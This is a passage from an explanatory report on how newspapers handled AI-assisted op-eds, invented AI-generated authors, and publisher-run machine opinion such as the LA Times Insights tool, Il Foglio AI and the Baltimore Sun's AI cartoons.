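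Some students and faculty called for the provost's firing. Palmer (2026), in *Dartmouth Provost’s “AI Dependency” Sparks Backlash*, describes their complaint as being about a double standard. Dartmouth students must acknowledge any generative AI they use in coursework, but the provost had not acknowledged using it in his column.

On September 25, Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, appointed a five-member committee chaired by a computer scientist and former provost. Its report, Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), is the most careful inquiry into any of these cases. The committee relied on Schnell's correspondence and on logs from his account with Claude, a chatbot that the college provides, and did not use an AI detector.

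The committee's remit went well beyond the op-ed. Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since arriving in July 2025. The committee concentrated on those he had written alone or as lead author, where the publisher had a rule on AI, records showed that he had used AI, and the published disclosure was missing or incomplete. It reported at least two breaches. Because the committee picked the cases where a breach would be easiest to establish, that figure is weak evidence about the rest of his work.

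The Post column was one of the two. The committee found that he had committed a "clear violation" of its policy by not telling the paper he had used AI.

The other was a paper on chemical kinetics. According to the logs, Schnell asked Claude to assess the manuscript as a peer reviewer would, correct the files directly, revise a figure and check a response that ChatGPT had written. The journal required authors to disclose such AI use, and he had disclosed none. Schnell told Beilock that the publisher began asking for disclosure in 2025 and that he had relied on earlier author instructions. The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. When he wrote to the journal in October to correct the omission, he mentioned ChatGPT but not Claude.

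The committee also concluded that he "was not forthcoming about his AI use" and had fallen short of three college codes. He had handed over his college laptop but not the logs from his personal chatbot accounts, and he had not met the committee. The committee noted that this limited its fact-finding. It was not conducting a disciplinary process and recommended no penalty.

Schnell resigned on October 28 and is leaving the university. Beilock wrote in Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) that "this was his decision." Palmer reports in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (2026) that the resignation came less than two weeks before faculty leaders were due to hold a vote of no confidence. Schnell referred the Associated Press to his lawyers, who did not immediately reply.

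One of the provost's defenders, Hendershott (2026), argues in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic* that the college spent years promoting AI and then made a scapegoat of a man who used it as an editor, and that refining expression is very different from outsourcing thought. This argument is somewhat persuasive as a defense of the column, if the provost's account of how he wrote it is accurate. It is weaker as a response to the committee, because the findings on disclosure and candor would stand even if every idea in every article had been his.

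His resignation is a poor guide to the consequences of signing a machine-written op-ed, because by October the dispute also covered scientific work and his answers to the inquiry, and his office involved upholding academic standards for everyone else.

### Jonathan Alpert, The New York Times

In a New York Times essay on November 25, 2026, Alpert, a psychotherapist who often writes opinion articles, argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted results from the AI detector Pangram indicating that more than 70% of the essay was likely AI-generated. Dupré (2026) repeated the test for *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, published on the technology site Futurism, and got the same figure.

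Alpert denies it. "I wrote the article myself," he told Dupré, adding that he sometimes accepts automatic spelling and grammar suggestions from his email or word processor. He also denied using AI to write the other articles she asked about. He pointed out the essay had gone through several rounds of revision with the Times's editors, and he suspected some of the criticism was politically motivated.

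Dupré compared Alpert's recent and older work. Pangram rated several of Alpert's 2026 articles as mostly or entirely AI-generated but classified articles from the 2010s, including one in the Times, as human-written. Alpert said that he could not explain the discrepancy, but that his writing had changed over two decades and that many editors had shaped it. The comparison makes it less likely that Pangram was flagging a style he has always had, but his style may have changed, and the scores can't establish how he wrote any particular article. There are no logs, drafts or admissions to corroborate the scores, so the accusation remains unproven.

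He asked, reasonably, whether writers must now document their process in case they have to defend themselves. Dartmouth could read Schnell's Claude logs because the college ran the account, but a newspaper has no right to look through a guest writer's computer. Saved drafts may be the only thing that helps a writer who did the work alone.

In May 2026 the Times forbade its contributors to use generative AI even to "clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. If Alpert's account is right, he complied. The Times did not respond to Dupré's request for comment for her December 1 article, and she reports no action by the paper.

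The Times does act when it has firmer evidence. In March 2026 it ended its relationship with a freelance book reviewer, Alex Preston, after a reader noticed that his review resembled an earlier one in The Guardian. Preston told the paper that an AI tool had put the Guardian material into his draft and he had failed to remove it. Anyone could compare the two reviews, and Preston confirmed what had happened, but neither kind of evidence exists for Alpert's essay.

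### How the outcomes compare

| Signatory and outlet | What AI did, and by whose account | Outlet's rule for contributors | What the outlet did | What happened to the signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Druckenmiller, Wall Street Journal | Helped write it, but not "the whole thing" (his) | None published | Defended it, no label | No penalty reported |
| Hausmann, Financial Times | Condensed a longer draft (the FT's) | Ban, with rare exceptions | Kept it, added a note | No further penalty reported |
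| Ellis, Sydney Morning Herald | Helped turn her own material into early drafts (hers and her university's) | No AI-written articles | Removed it | Her university defended her |
| Tarnawsky, Crikey | Proofreading, subheadings, some phrasing (hers) | Total ban, not sent to her | Removed four articles | No further penalty reported |
| Schnell, Washington Post | Refined arguments, checked grammar (his) | Writers must confirm they used no AI | Cited its policy, would not discuss the column | Resigned as provost after an inquiry |
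| Alpert, New York Times | Nothing (his) | Ban | Did not respond to Futurism | Public accusations, which he denies |

The amount of AI text in a piece predicts very little about how editors responded. Druckenmiller used the most and fared best, while Tarnawsky used the least and fared worst. Pangram's scores for the two August columns fit this pattern, since the Journal left alone an article rated 100% AI while the FT added a note to one rated 79%. Most of the other accounts come from the people accused, who have reason to play down their AI use. But the pattern doesn't depend on whether Tarnawsky left anything out, because the modest use she described was enough for Crikey to remove her work.

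Whether the outlet has a published rule for contributors is a much better predictor of whether it will act publicly. Among the five confirmed cases, the one paper without a rule did nothing to the article, and all of the four with a rule except the Post acted publicly. But having a rule doesn't predict how severe the response will be. The FT and the Herald both prohibit AI-written articles, and one added a note while the other deleted the piece.

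Editors also seem to need confirmation of AI use before they act. The FT, the Herald and Crikey each acted on AI use that they considered established, and no paper in this group withdrew an article over a detector score alone. That protects writers who have been wrongly flagged, but it also gives contributors a reason to hide their AI use. At a newspaper with a total ban, a contributor who admits that a chatbot improved a few sentences gives the editor grounds to remove the article, while one who hides much heavier use leaves the editor with only a detector score. Crikey removed four of Tarnawsky's articles after she told it what she had done.

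### Does prominence buy leniency?

Dhawan (2026) writes in the headline of her Fortune commentary, *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire*, that for everyone else it can be "a career-ending scandal." Axios reporters noted how differently people had reacted to Hausmann, but thought it unclear whether writers who aren't billionaires could get away with what Druckenmiller did.

The outcomes fit the charge at first sight. The editor defended a famous investor, a well-known Harvard economist got a note, and two less famous Australians had their work removed.

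These people wrote for different newspapers, so differences in their treatment may not reflect their standing. Crikey bans AI for everyone, and nothing suggests it would have made an exception for a hedge fund manager. Hausmann's standing did not spare him a public note. Schnell, who held one of the most senior posts in American higher education, suffered the heaviest personal consequences of the six. His prominence probably hurt him, because a provost who writes about AI cheating attracts scrutiny that an unknown contributor would escape.

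Schnell also had an employer that could investigate him. Druckenmiller runs his own family office, so nobody else could penalize him once the Journal had declined to act. What looks like editors' leniency toward rich contributors may partly be the result of those contributors having no employer to penalize them.

Six cases at six outlets can't properly separate the two explanations. The comparison between Hausmann and Ellis comes closest, since both are professors whose publishers prohibit AI-written articles. But AI shortened an existing draft for Hausmann and contributed to Ellis's early drafts, which could explain the difference without any favoritism.

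At the Journal, though, the two explanations are hard to tell apart even in principle, because the rule itself considers the author's standing. Gigot asks whether the argument is original and whether the author has "the standing and credibility to make it." He vouched for Druckenmiller because of a long relationship, which no newcomer can offer. The Journal could therefore apply its test consistently to every contributor and still favor the ones it already knows.

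Gigot has a decent answer, that opinion pages have always chosen guests partly for who they are. Readers care about Druckenmiller's view of the bond market because he has decades of experience in markets, whatever he used to write it down. That justifies inviting him, but it's less clear that it justifies leaving out a label, since readers could value his judgment just as highly if they knew how he produced the prose. His case doesn't show what the Journal would do with an unknown contributor who gave NOTUS the same cheerful answer.

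## How did invented authors get onto opinion pages?

The Wall Street Journal had known Stanley Druckenmiller for years, so Paul Gigot could vouch for him. Most people who offer an article to a newspaper are strangers to its editors, who judge them by what they send in an email. The Irish Times in 2023 and the Mississippi Free Press in 2026 each received an article from someone who had invented its author.

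### The Irish Times, May 2023

On May 11, 2023, The Irish Times published an online column headlined "Irish women's obsession with fake tan is problematic." The byline was Adriana Acosta-Cortez, supposedly a 29-year-old healthcare administrator from Ecuador living in north Dublin, according to ITV's *Irish Times apology over apparent artificial intelligence composed article* (2023). According to Lee's (2023) summary for Fox News, the column argued that women who use fake tan mock people with naturally dark skin. It became the second most-read item on the paper's website, and people argued about it on the radio and social media.

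Readers also began to doubt the author's photograph, and the paper took the column down on Friday. The computer scientist Alan Smeaton thought the picture "was the giveaway," because nobody can reliably tell fake text from authentic text (Insight Centre's *Prof Alan Smeaton talks to RTE about the Irish Times* (2023)).

Ruadhán Mac Cormaic, the editor of The Irish Times, apologized on Sunday. The opinion desk had spent several days working on the piece with its supposed author and had taken everything in good faith. In his statement in the paper, he called the episode "a deliberate and coordinated deception" but didn't explain why he thought it was coordinated. He also admitted to "a gap in our pre-publication procedures."

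Someone running a Twitter account in Acosta-Cortez's name then told The Guardian that they were an Irish college student who had used GPT-4 for about 80% of the text and the image generator DALL-E 2 for the photograph, according to an AFP summary of the interview in The Jakarta Post's *Irish newspaper apologises over fake AI article* (2023). They said they wanted to start a debate about how extreme arguments over identity politics had become, and to "give my friends a laugh." These claims are unconfirmed, and an Irish news site cautioned that weekend that it was unclear whether the account belonged to the hoaxer (The Journal's *Irish Times apologises for hoax article* (2023)).

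Mac Cormaic announced a review and promised more robust procedures, but he didn't say what they would be. The paper's guidance for contributors gives some idea of its current checks. In The Irish Times' *Irish abroad* (2025), the desk that publishes Irish people living overseas says it verifies the identity of first-time contributors. It asks for a phone number and, if they have one, a LinkedIn profile, and refuses anything that AI has generated or modified. Letter writers must give a postal address and phone numbers and may get a call to authenticate them, according to The Irish Times' *Letters to the Editor guidelines*.

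The Irish Times opinion desk's guide says outside writers should explain in an email who they are and why they feel qualified, but it mentions no identity check. The published rules therefore require someone writing a 100-word letter to be reachable by phone, but not someone writing a 900-word opinion piece. The guide is undated and may well be older than the hoax, since one of its examples is an acronym from the pandemic. The desk may also check more than the guide describes. None of these documents mentions the hoax, so any connection with the review is a guess.

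The Gist's *The AIrish Times* argues that the newspaper was fixing the wrong problem. According to the piece, nobody in Ireland was worrying about fake tan, and the newspaper ran the column to provoke people into clicking. On this view, the content was the real breach of trust, and the column would have been just as bad if a real immigrant had written it, although the newspaper could then have defended it as somebody's sincere opinion.

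That seems at least partly right. Mac Cormaic himself said the argument had "been aired in other countries," and confirming the author's name would not have made it more original. But an invented author can get published without a provocative argument, as a much duller column showed three years later.

### The Mississippi Free Press, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, the Mississippi Free Press ran *The gig economy is affecting our communities* in Voices, its opinion section. The supposed author was a content writer in West Virginia who had once worked in Mississippi. Few readers would object to the column, which recounts memories of front porches in the Delta, expresses regret that freelancers trade colleagues for algorithms, and recommends benefits that follow workers from job to job.

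The column would also be hard to check because it cites "different studies" and unnamed researchers, and identifies no employer, neighbor or town. It does include many emotional details. The narrator's two daughters have to wait for ice cream when a client pays late, and the narrator sometimes doubts that clients realize they are dealing with a human being.

Kevin Edwards, the Voices editor at Mississippi Free Press, noticed nothing unusual until the author of a column sent an invoice with a different name on it. He described what he did next in *We Unknowingly Published an AI Column by a Fake Author*. The social media links in the author's email signature were all dead or nonexistent. When he searched for the name together with a company from the author's résumé, he found another editor who had dealt with the same writer and spotted the ruse before publishing anything. The headshot was AI-generated.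 Edwards then checked other recent submissions from new writers and found a "raft" of AI-generated columns by fake authors, apparently from outside the country, none of which he had published.

"The mistake was mine," Edwards wrote. He pulled three more columns he had planned to run because he noticed similar signs in them. He doesn't explain how he established that a language model wrote the published column, and he considers AI detectors unreliable. All the evidence he lists is about the author, so the false identity is better documented than the use of a language model.

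The outlet is preparing an AI policy and training its staff. It also plans to revise opinion pieces more rigorously, recruit freelancers through local networks and favor topics based in Mississippi. Favoring local topics may help more than it seems to, because an editor who has lived in the Delta can ask questions about a place that a chatbot user in another country would struggle to answer.

### Margaux Blanchard and Victoria Goldiee

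The same approach had already worked for features and personal essays. In May 2025, Wired published a feature under the name Margaux Blanchard about couples who married in online spaces. The writer had responded to editing notes "promptly and amiably," according to Wired's account, which Talking Biz News quotes. But the writer could not provide enough information for Wired's payments system and insisted on PayPal or a check.

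An editor who became suspicious ran the story through two AI detectors, and both rated it as likely human-written. Wired concluded that it was "an AI fabrication" only after looking more closely at the details and writing to the author again. In a passage quoted by Press Gazette, it admitted that the story had not received a proper fact-check or an edit by someone more senior, both of which first-time contributors should generally get.

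Business Insider published two first-person essays by a contributor who misrepresented their identity. It widened its investigation after Press Gazette's reporting on Blanchard and removed 38 essays in total, according to Tobitt. The editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, cited concerns about the authors' "identity or veracity," so some of the 38 may not have been machine-written.

In the other case, four publications removed articles by Victoria Goldiee after Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local in Toronto, looked into a pitch he had received under that name. People quoted in earlier articles told him they had never spoken to her. The Guardian took down a first-person essay about music, which included the line "the future of our music is not written by algorithm," and cited editorial standards.

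Someone answered when Hune-Brown called, so Goldiee may be a real person, and nobody has shown that the name is invented. The editor of a Scottish legal journal, one of the four publications, concluded only that quotations in its article were probably fabricated.

### What the editors relied on

Opinion editors look for first-hand experience, and whoever invents an author can invent that experience too. The fake tan piece relied on a young Ecuadorian's view of Irish women, and the gig economy piece relied on years of chasing late payments. Editors can't look up private details such as whether a writer's daughters had to wait for ice cream.

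Editors have also tended to trust outside contributors to be truthful. Years before the hoax, an email apparently from an Irish Times manager said that staff checked the facts in staff articles, but that for outside columns "there is an assumption that the assertions therein are correct." When Tranum asked the paper about this for *Irish Times Fails to Live up to Its Principles*, its duty editor denied that op-eds went unedited. Either way, some trust made sense when a convincing fake took a lot of work.

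Writing a fluent article used to be most of the work of placing a column under an invented name. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an outlet pays $200 for a column and accepts one fake in 50. If each fake takes half a day to write, the faker works 25 days for $200. With a chatbot and five minutes per column, the faker earns the same $200 in a little over four hours, and can send variations to other outlets. City AM's *Mass hallucinations* quotes a desk head at a British tabloid who described "a blizzard" of AI pitches.

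Someone inventing an author used to need a real person's photo for the headshot, which an editor might trace with an image search. Image generators can now produce a face that appears nowhere else online. Readers caught the generated headshot that The Irish Times published in 2023, but the generators have improved a great deal since then.

Editors can no longer assume that a contributor who is pleasant to work with is real. Anyone can paste an editor's notes into a chatbot and return a revised draft within minutes, with a new anecdote if the editor wants one.

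Authors send editors links to published research and to their own social media profiles. The research links may well be genuine, but they support claims in the article and don't show that the author exists. The profile links are supposed to show that. In Mississippi, clicking on them before publication would have been enough to expose the fakery, although a more careful faker could have set up a few accounts first. The Grind, a Toronto magazine that delayed an issue in 2025 over suspected AI submissions, asked its writers about their sources. Tobitt reports that some sent fake phone numbers and addresses for people they claimed to have interviewed.

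Earlier bylines can mislead editors because they look like the best evidence that a writer is real, suggesting that another editor has already checked. The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* points out that Blanchard had bylines in Wired and Business Insider. But Wired had skipped its usual checks, so an editor impressed by that byline would have been relying on checks that nobody had done. Editors are much less likely to see a writer's failed attempts. The editor who had seen through the Mississippi author could have warned Edwards, but Edwards didn't find that editor until the column was out. By contrast, when Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, received a suspicious pitch from Blanchard, he alerted Press Gazette, and its reporting led other outlets to check what they had published.

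### Money, pranks and politics

Money is the most likely motive in most of these cases. The Mississippi author sent an invoice, and Blanchard pressed for payment by an unusual route. Hune-Brown believed that the writer behind the Goldiee articles came from Nigeria or still lived there, which might suggest an economic motive. These are inferences, since none of the people involved has publicly explained their actions.

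The prank at The Irish Times is the only case with a stated motive, and that comes from an account whose owner nobody has identified. The prank was partly political, since one aim was to ridicule a style of argument, but nothing connects it to a party, a government or an organized campaign. The other cases show no sign of political influence as a motive.

That is less reassuring than it sounds. Wired and the Mississippi Free Press both became suspicious because the author wanted to be paid, and fakes caught that way will always be people who wanted money. Someone who wanted only to publish an argument could waive the fee, and neither outlet would have had its first clue.

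### What an identity check catches, and what it costs

At Wired, the payments system was the first step that required the author to provide identifying details, and that step came only after publication. Collecting those details beforehand would probably have stopped the story. In Mississippi, checking the links or the name on the payment details earlier would have prevented publication.

A phone call alone might not have exposed the Irish Times hoax, because a student could have found someone to pose as Acosta-Cortez. Acosta-Cortez was supposedly a healthcare administrator, and a call to the employer would have been much harder to fake.

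Even a thorough identity check establishes only who is submitting the article. It would have passed all the real contributors who signed AI-assisted drafts in 2026, and it would pass a real person who lends their name to someone else's text. It also doesn't test the article's claims. If Goldiee is a real name, a passport would have matched it, but the article would still have contained the disputed quotations. The safeguard against those was a fact-check, which Wired skipped.

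Some checks burden genuine newcomers more than others. A phone call takes only a few minutes. A professional profile is harder for a cleaner or a recent immigrant to provide than for a consultant, which is presumably why the Irish Times desk asks for one only from people who have it. Some writers have good reason to hide their names from an employer or an abusive relative, and a paper can check their identity privately and still publish them under a pseudonym. Recruiting through local networks puts newcomers at a greater disadvantage because it favors people someone at the paper already knows.

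Suspicion based on style may be the most unfair. The editors of The Grind learned to distrust writers who sent an eloquent pitch followed by awkward emails. A faker using a chatbot might write this way, but so might an honest writer who had help polishing the pitch because English is their second language. Edwards, who pulled three columns after noticing warning signs, called it "unfortunate" that he now has to treat new writers with suspicion.

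Papers can avoid most of the work of checking contributors' identities by waiting until they have accepted an article, then checking before they publish it. The Irish Times receives many submissions every day but prints only one or two op-eds by outside contributors, so its opinion desk would need to call only one or two people a day.

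## What happened when publishers let a machine give the opinion?

The Guardian, the Los Angeles Times and the Italian daily Il Foglio knowingly published machine-written opinion and told readers that it was machine-written. Checking the writer's identity doesn't help in these cases, because the papers themselves asked for the text. The important questions are what each paper asked for and whether anyone read the result before publication.

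### The Guardian's robot op-ed, September 2020

More than two years before ChatGPT came out, The Guardian published an op-ed credited to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. The headline was "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?"

In a note under the essay, the editors explained that they had written the instructions, which asked for about 500 words in simple language on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. They had also written an opening for GPT-3 to continue, in which the speaker introduces itself as an artificial intelligence, mentions Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race and asks to be believed. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, entered both, and the model produced eight essays.

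The editors picked the parts they liked best from each of the eight essays, cutting lines and rearranging paragraphs, though they could have run one essay whole. They said this took less time than editing many human op-eds. If each essay was the requested length, they had about 4,000 words to choose from.

The headline was partly misleading. GPT-3 wrote the sentences, but people at The Guardian had chosen the subject, the side, the first-person voice and the order of the argument. Critics objected that readers could not judge how well GPT-3 wrote without seeing the eight originals.

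Editors also cut and rearrange human op-eds, but a human writer sees the changes and can object if the piece no longer makes the argument they intended. GPT-3 could not object, and it had no intended argument. The editors left in the line "I know that I will not be able to avoid destroying humankind," although the essay was meant to reassure readers that AI would not do so.

None of this did much harm. The essay was a demonstration of a new technology, and readers had little reason to take it for The Guardian's own opinion of AI.

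### How Insights worked

The Los Angeles Times planned a more permanent use of machines to present other people's opinions, at a time when it had almost stopped publishing its own. Patrick Soon-Shiong, a medical entrepreneur who bought the paper in 2018, stopped its editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election. Three of the six people who wrote its editorials resigned in protest, and the other three had left by the following spring. The paper used to run unsigned editorials six days a week. By April 2025 it listed only two board members, Soon-Shiong and the executive editor, who were usually too busy to write any, according to Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025), an Associated Press report.

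Soon-Shiong first described the idea in December 2024 as a "bias meter" for any news story, then clarified that it would rate only editorials and opinion columns. Sisi Wei of the nonprofit newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup thought the name was wrong. In Reynolds Journalism Institute's *System error* (2025), she calls such a tool an "ideology classifier," a term that avoids the harder question of what counts as biased, and to whom.

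The finished tool, Insights, appeared on March 3, 2025. Soon-Shiong (2025), in *A letter to readers*, announced it together with a new label, "Voices," for anything written from a point of view, including reviews and news commentary. On some Voices articles, readers would find an Insights button. A reader who clicked it got three things:

- a rating of the article on a five-point scale (Left, Center Left, Center, Center Right or Right)
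- a short summary of the article's ideas, with annotations
- a list headed "Different views on the topic," with links to sources

TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reports that the newspaper worked with Particle, a news startup founded by former Twitter engineers, on the political ratings and used Perplexity, an AI search company, to identify the ideas in an article. According to Reilly's *The LA Times’ new AI tool sympathized with the KKK*, Soon-Shiong gave CNN a different emphasis, crediting the newspaper's own content management system, Graphene, which he said had been developed with external AI models and decades of Times articles. Both accounts may be true, but they leave it unclear which system wrote any particular sentence.

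No journalist reviewed the output before readers saw it. The paper wrote in its explainer that the editorial staff did not create the analysis, that Insights made no judgment on any viewpoint, and that readers who noticed an error should report it.

### The note about the Klan

On February 25, the columnist Gustavo Arellano wrote about Anaheim, the Orange County city that voted four members of the Ku Klux Klan off its council a century earlier. He called the Klan's presence "a stain" on a place that likes to celebrate the positive, and argued that the city should remember it. The paper switched on Insights a week later, so it was adding generated views to articles its writers had finished before the tool existed.

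In a sentence quoted by TheWrap, the tool wrote under "Different views on the topic" that some local histories present the 1920s Klan as the result of a white Protestant culture reacting to changes in society "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat." Another note attributed to unnamed critics the argument that attention to the Klan distracts from Anaheim's modern identity as a diverse city.

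Ryan Mac, a reporter at The New York Times, noticed the passage on March 4, the day after the launch, and posted about it. Within hours the paper removed Insights from Arellano's column but left it on others. Soon-Shiong told CNN that day he had not seen the column or the notes. He took the removal as proof that the system had "checks and balances," and called the episode a good lesson that AI "is not fully there yet."

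A reporter at a rival newspaper provided that check. Soon-Shiong explained the lack of an earlier one by saying that a team oversaw the tool but found it hard to validate every response in real time at that scale. This may have been true of a launch that also covered older articles, but it is less convincing for new ones. If the paper published 20 Voices articles a day (a made-up number) and an editor spent three minutes on the notes for each, the work would take an hour a day.

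The paper's union had objected to the approach itself. Matt Hamilton, then the union's vice chair, said that "AI-generated analysis unvetted by editorial staff" would do little for trust in the media, and the union argued that the money would have been better spent on journalists in the field, according to The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day*. The Present Age, a newsletter, accused the paper of breaking the most basic rule for AI in journalism, keeping a human in the loop. Readers commenting on Soon-Shiong's letter were overwhelmingly negative. One asked, "Can we replace Soon-Shiong with AI instead?", according to CTV News' *LA Times adds AI-generated counterpoints to opinion pieces*.

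Arellano was much calmer. He responded at once that the AI "actually got that right," because people in Orange County had been minimizing the 1920s Klan ever since it happened. In a column that Friday, which Michael Davis summarizes in a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), Arellano argued that the tool had described some local accounts as playing down the Klan, which was the point of his original column, and had not played it down itself. He found the other two notes "wildly out of context."

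Arellano is right about the wording. The sentence attributes the view to local accounts and ends by criticizing them for "minimizing its ideological threat." Several reports dropped that ending or described the view as the tool's own. The Associated Press found that some people at the paper also thought the backlash was overblown.

But readers would have seen the sentence in a list of views opposing the column, where a true statement about how some people excuse the Klan looks like an excuse for the Klan. An editor could have fixed this in a minute by moving the sentence to the summary, where it belonged.

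### When there is no other side worth giving

Moving one sentence wouldn't have solved the underlying problem, because the list would still have had to include a different view. The format is based on the assumption that every opinion has an opposite worth printing, which is true for many columns. If a columnist wants a new stadium, somebody has reasons to oppose it, and readers are better off knowing those reasons.

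Arellano's column made two claims, that the Klan was a disgrace and that Anaheim should talk about it more. Reasonable people can dispute the second. They might think the city has discussed the Klan enough, or prefer that schools use their limited history lessons for something else. But a tool that looks for opposition to the column as a whole could also dispute the first claim, which is more prominent.

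If opinion editors can't find a decent case against an article, they don't run one, and no reader notices the omission. A publisher could likewise let a tool return no opposing view, or have it describe a discredited position along with the reasons historians reject it. Either way, somebody has to decide which positions deserve to be presented. The Los Angeles Times ruled out that decision, the one Insights most needed, by promising that the tool would make no judgment on viewpoints.

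Deciding is also harder than the Klan example suggests. *The end of the op-ed* (Walfisz, 2025) collects other notes from the same tool. Below a column by LZ Granderson on the removal of LGBTQ+ material from government bodies, the tool cited conservative advocates who contend that LGBTQ+ visibility policies promote "toxic normalization." Some readers would find that as offensive as the note on the Klan, while others would recognize it as the position of people then influential in Washington, which a well-informed reader should know about. Below a column by Jackie Calmes comparing the Trump administration with Nazi Germany, the opposing note was that Trump's actions lack the "systemic violence" of Hitler's regime, a point many of the president's critics would accept.

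An owner who can stop a machine from expressing indefensible views can also stop it from expressing inconvenient ones. Human editors have the same power over what they publish, but their choices appear under their names, and contributors whose articles they reject can complain elsewhere.

The tool also made more obvious mistakes. The law professor Joan Williams had written that campaigners for inclusion kept their vision of full LGBTQ+ rights while changing their tactics. Insights generated a warning against conceding on those rights, as if she had proposed it. The counterargument generated for a column by the Republican commentator Scott Jennings about the Los Angeles wildfires omitted perhaps the clearest objection, Trump's threat to withhold federal aid. A Nieman Lab review cited by CNN found weak sources, duplicated citations, and links to pages that did not contain the points attributed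 to them.

When an op-ed page wants another side, it usually asks someone who holds that view to write it. Had that happened here, Williams could have replied that her opponent had misread her. Instead, her opponents were unnamed "others" who "reject the premise," and none of them had read her article.

### Does a slant rating close readers' minds?

The Klan note got most of the attention, but the AI-generated rating at the top of L.A. Times opinion articles may have been the worse idea. Benton (2025) argues in *There’s another reason the L.A. Times’ AI-generated opinion ratings are bad* that the rating makes the articles less persuasive by "increasing the cost of changing your mind."

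The reasoning is roughly that a conservative reader who comes across an argument about, say, water policy can agree with it without giving anything up. Once the paper labels the argument "Center Left," agreeing means siding with political opponents. The reader has learned nothing new about water and now has a reason to resist. Readers on the center left learn that the article is for people like them, which they may well have guessed. Davis also expects the rating to drive away the few readers from the other side who had turned up.

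Matt K. Lewis's experience shows how this might go wrong. Lewis, a self-described Reagan Republican, had just joined the paper as a columnist and believed he was part of its effort to add conservative voices. Insights rated his column on the cruelty of Trump's second administration "center-left." Lewis was amused and took the rating as a sign of how little such labels mean, though he liked the tool in general and thought its counterpoints "very fair." Yet a Republican critic of Trump is most useful to readers who would dismiss the same criticism from a Democrat, and the rating made his column look to those readers as if a Democrat might as well have written it. Insights also rated Jennings, whose column on the fires made right-leaning arguments, as a centrist.

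There is a case for labeling an article's slant. It is slightly odd for a newspaper to want to hide the slant to get past readers' defenses, and a reader new to American politics might welcome a guide. Newspapers have long told readers that a guest writer is a former Republican official or works for a trade union, which also suggests a likely slant. Readers can check those facts, though, and decide what to make of them. Jack Bandy, a computer scientist quoted in *System error*, doubted that a bare score on a five-point scale was much use, and suggested that a tool could at least point to the evidence, such as a phrase that is more common in anti-immigrant rhetoric.

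Benton's argument is a prediction about readers, and the Los Angeles Times has released no figures that would test it. The Associated Press asked the paper's management how readers were responding to Insights and got no reply.

### What became of the tool

The paper did not scrap Insights, though headlines about the tool lasting one day gave some people that impression. Six weeks after the launch, it was still rating columns, and still only on commentary. Later in 2025, Hamilton, by then the union's chair, was complaining about the "bias meter" in a newsletter to members, according to Los Angeles Business Journal's *Looking at LAT's Plan*.

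In July 2026, the Los Angeles Times page about the tool, *L.A. Times Insights*, still described it in the present tense and invited feedback. This is weak evidence that the button still appears on new columns, since the page may be out of date. The paper has made no prominent announcement that it has discontinued the tool.

### Il Foglio's artificial edition

Two weeks after Insights appeared, Il Foglio, a small Italian daily with conservative liberal politics, went much further. On March 18, 2025, it began selling a four-page supplement, Il Foglio AI, with the regular paper, and billed it as the first daily on newsstands created entirely with artificial intelligence. A chatbot wrote the articles, headlines and editorials.

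The editor, Claudio Cerasa, said his journalists would only put questions to the AI and read the answers. That understates their role, since whoever asks the questions decides what the paper covers and, often, which side it takes. The first issue included a piece on Italian admirers of Trump and another on Vladimir Putin's broken promises. Reporters who read it found the prose clear and grammatical but noticed that the news articles quoted no human beings. The AI also wrote letters to the editor for the last page. One asked whether AI would make humans useless, and the reply was that AI did not yet know how to order a coffee without getting the sugar wrong.

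Readers of Il Foglio AI could hardly miss that a machine had written it, because the name was on the front page and the paper had advertised it as an experiment. It is a simpler case than Insights because readers had no reason to expect a columnist's own views.

After a month, Cerasa told Reuters that the experiment had succeeded and increased sales. He had been struck by the model's capacity for irony. He planned to keep the AI section as a weekly feature and to use AI for occasional articles on subjects that nobody on staff knew much about, such as astronomy. He did not want AI to replace his journalists.

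The astronomy plan deserves more suspicion than the irony. A journalist can read a machine-written polemic about Italian politics and see where it goes wrong. If nobody at the paper understands the subject, somebody can still read the article before publication but will catch far fewer mistakes. The increase in sales is also weak evidence, since curiosity about a novelty could have caused it.

Of these cases, the weekly section comes closest to a standing machine columnist, since it has a name and a regular slot. Its only opinions that carry over from week to week come from the person typing the questions.

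### Cartoons in Baltimore

In late summer 2026, the practice reached editorial cartoons, which argue mostly without words. The Baltimore Sun had let its staff cartoonist, Kevin Kallaugher, go a year earlier. Its editorial cartoon for September 4 carried the note "Produced using artificial intelligence tools by The Baltimore Sun editorial staff." The Daily Cartoonist, the trade site that spotted it, called AI Kallaugher's replacement in *Baltimore Sun Going With A.I. Cartoons* (2026).

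The cartoon was not the Baltimore Sun's first made with A.I., and The Daily Cartoonist stressed in *More About Baltimore Sun’s A.I. (Anti-Integrity) Cartoons* (2026) that it had never claimed otherwise. Popverse, which covers comics, traced the series back to August 25 and counted five cartoons by September 5. The Sun also kept printing syndicated cartoons by human artists.

Critics mostly thought The Baltimore Sun's AI cartoons were bad. Varela (2026), in *Saying No to AI Slop — and The Baltimore Sun*, describes one that shows Mayor Brandon Scott meeting supporters, with bizarre speech balloons, "deer-in-the-headlights gazes" and random items on a checklist. Truthdig's *Baltimore Sun Embarrasses Itself With AI Slop Cartoons* (2026) reports that cartoonists were "horrified and disgusted." The cartoonists aren't neutral judges, because their jobs are at stake, but they know what a cartoon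 is supposed to do.

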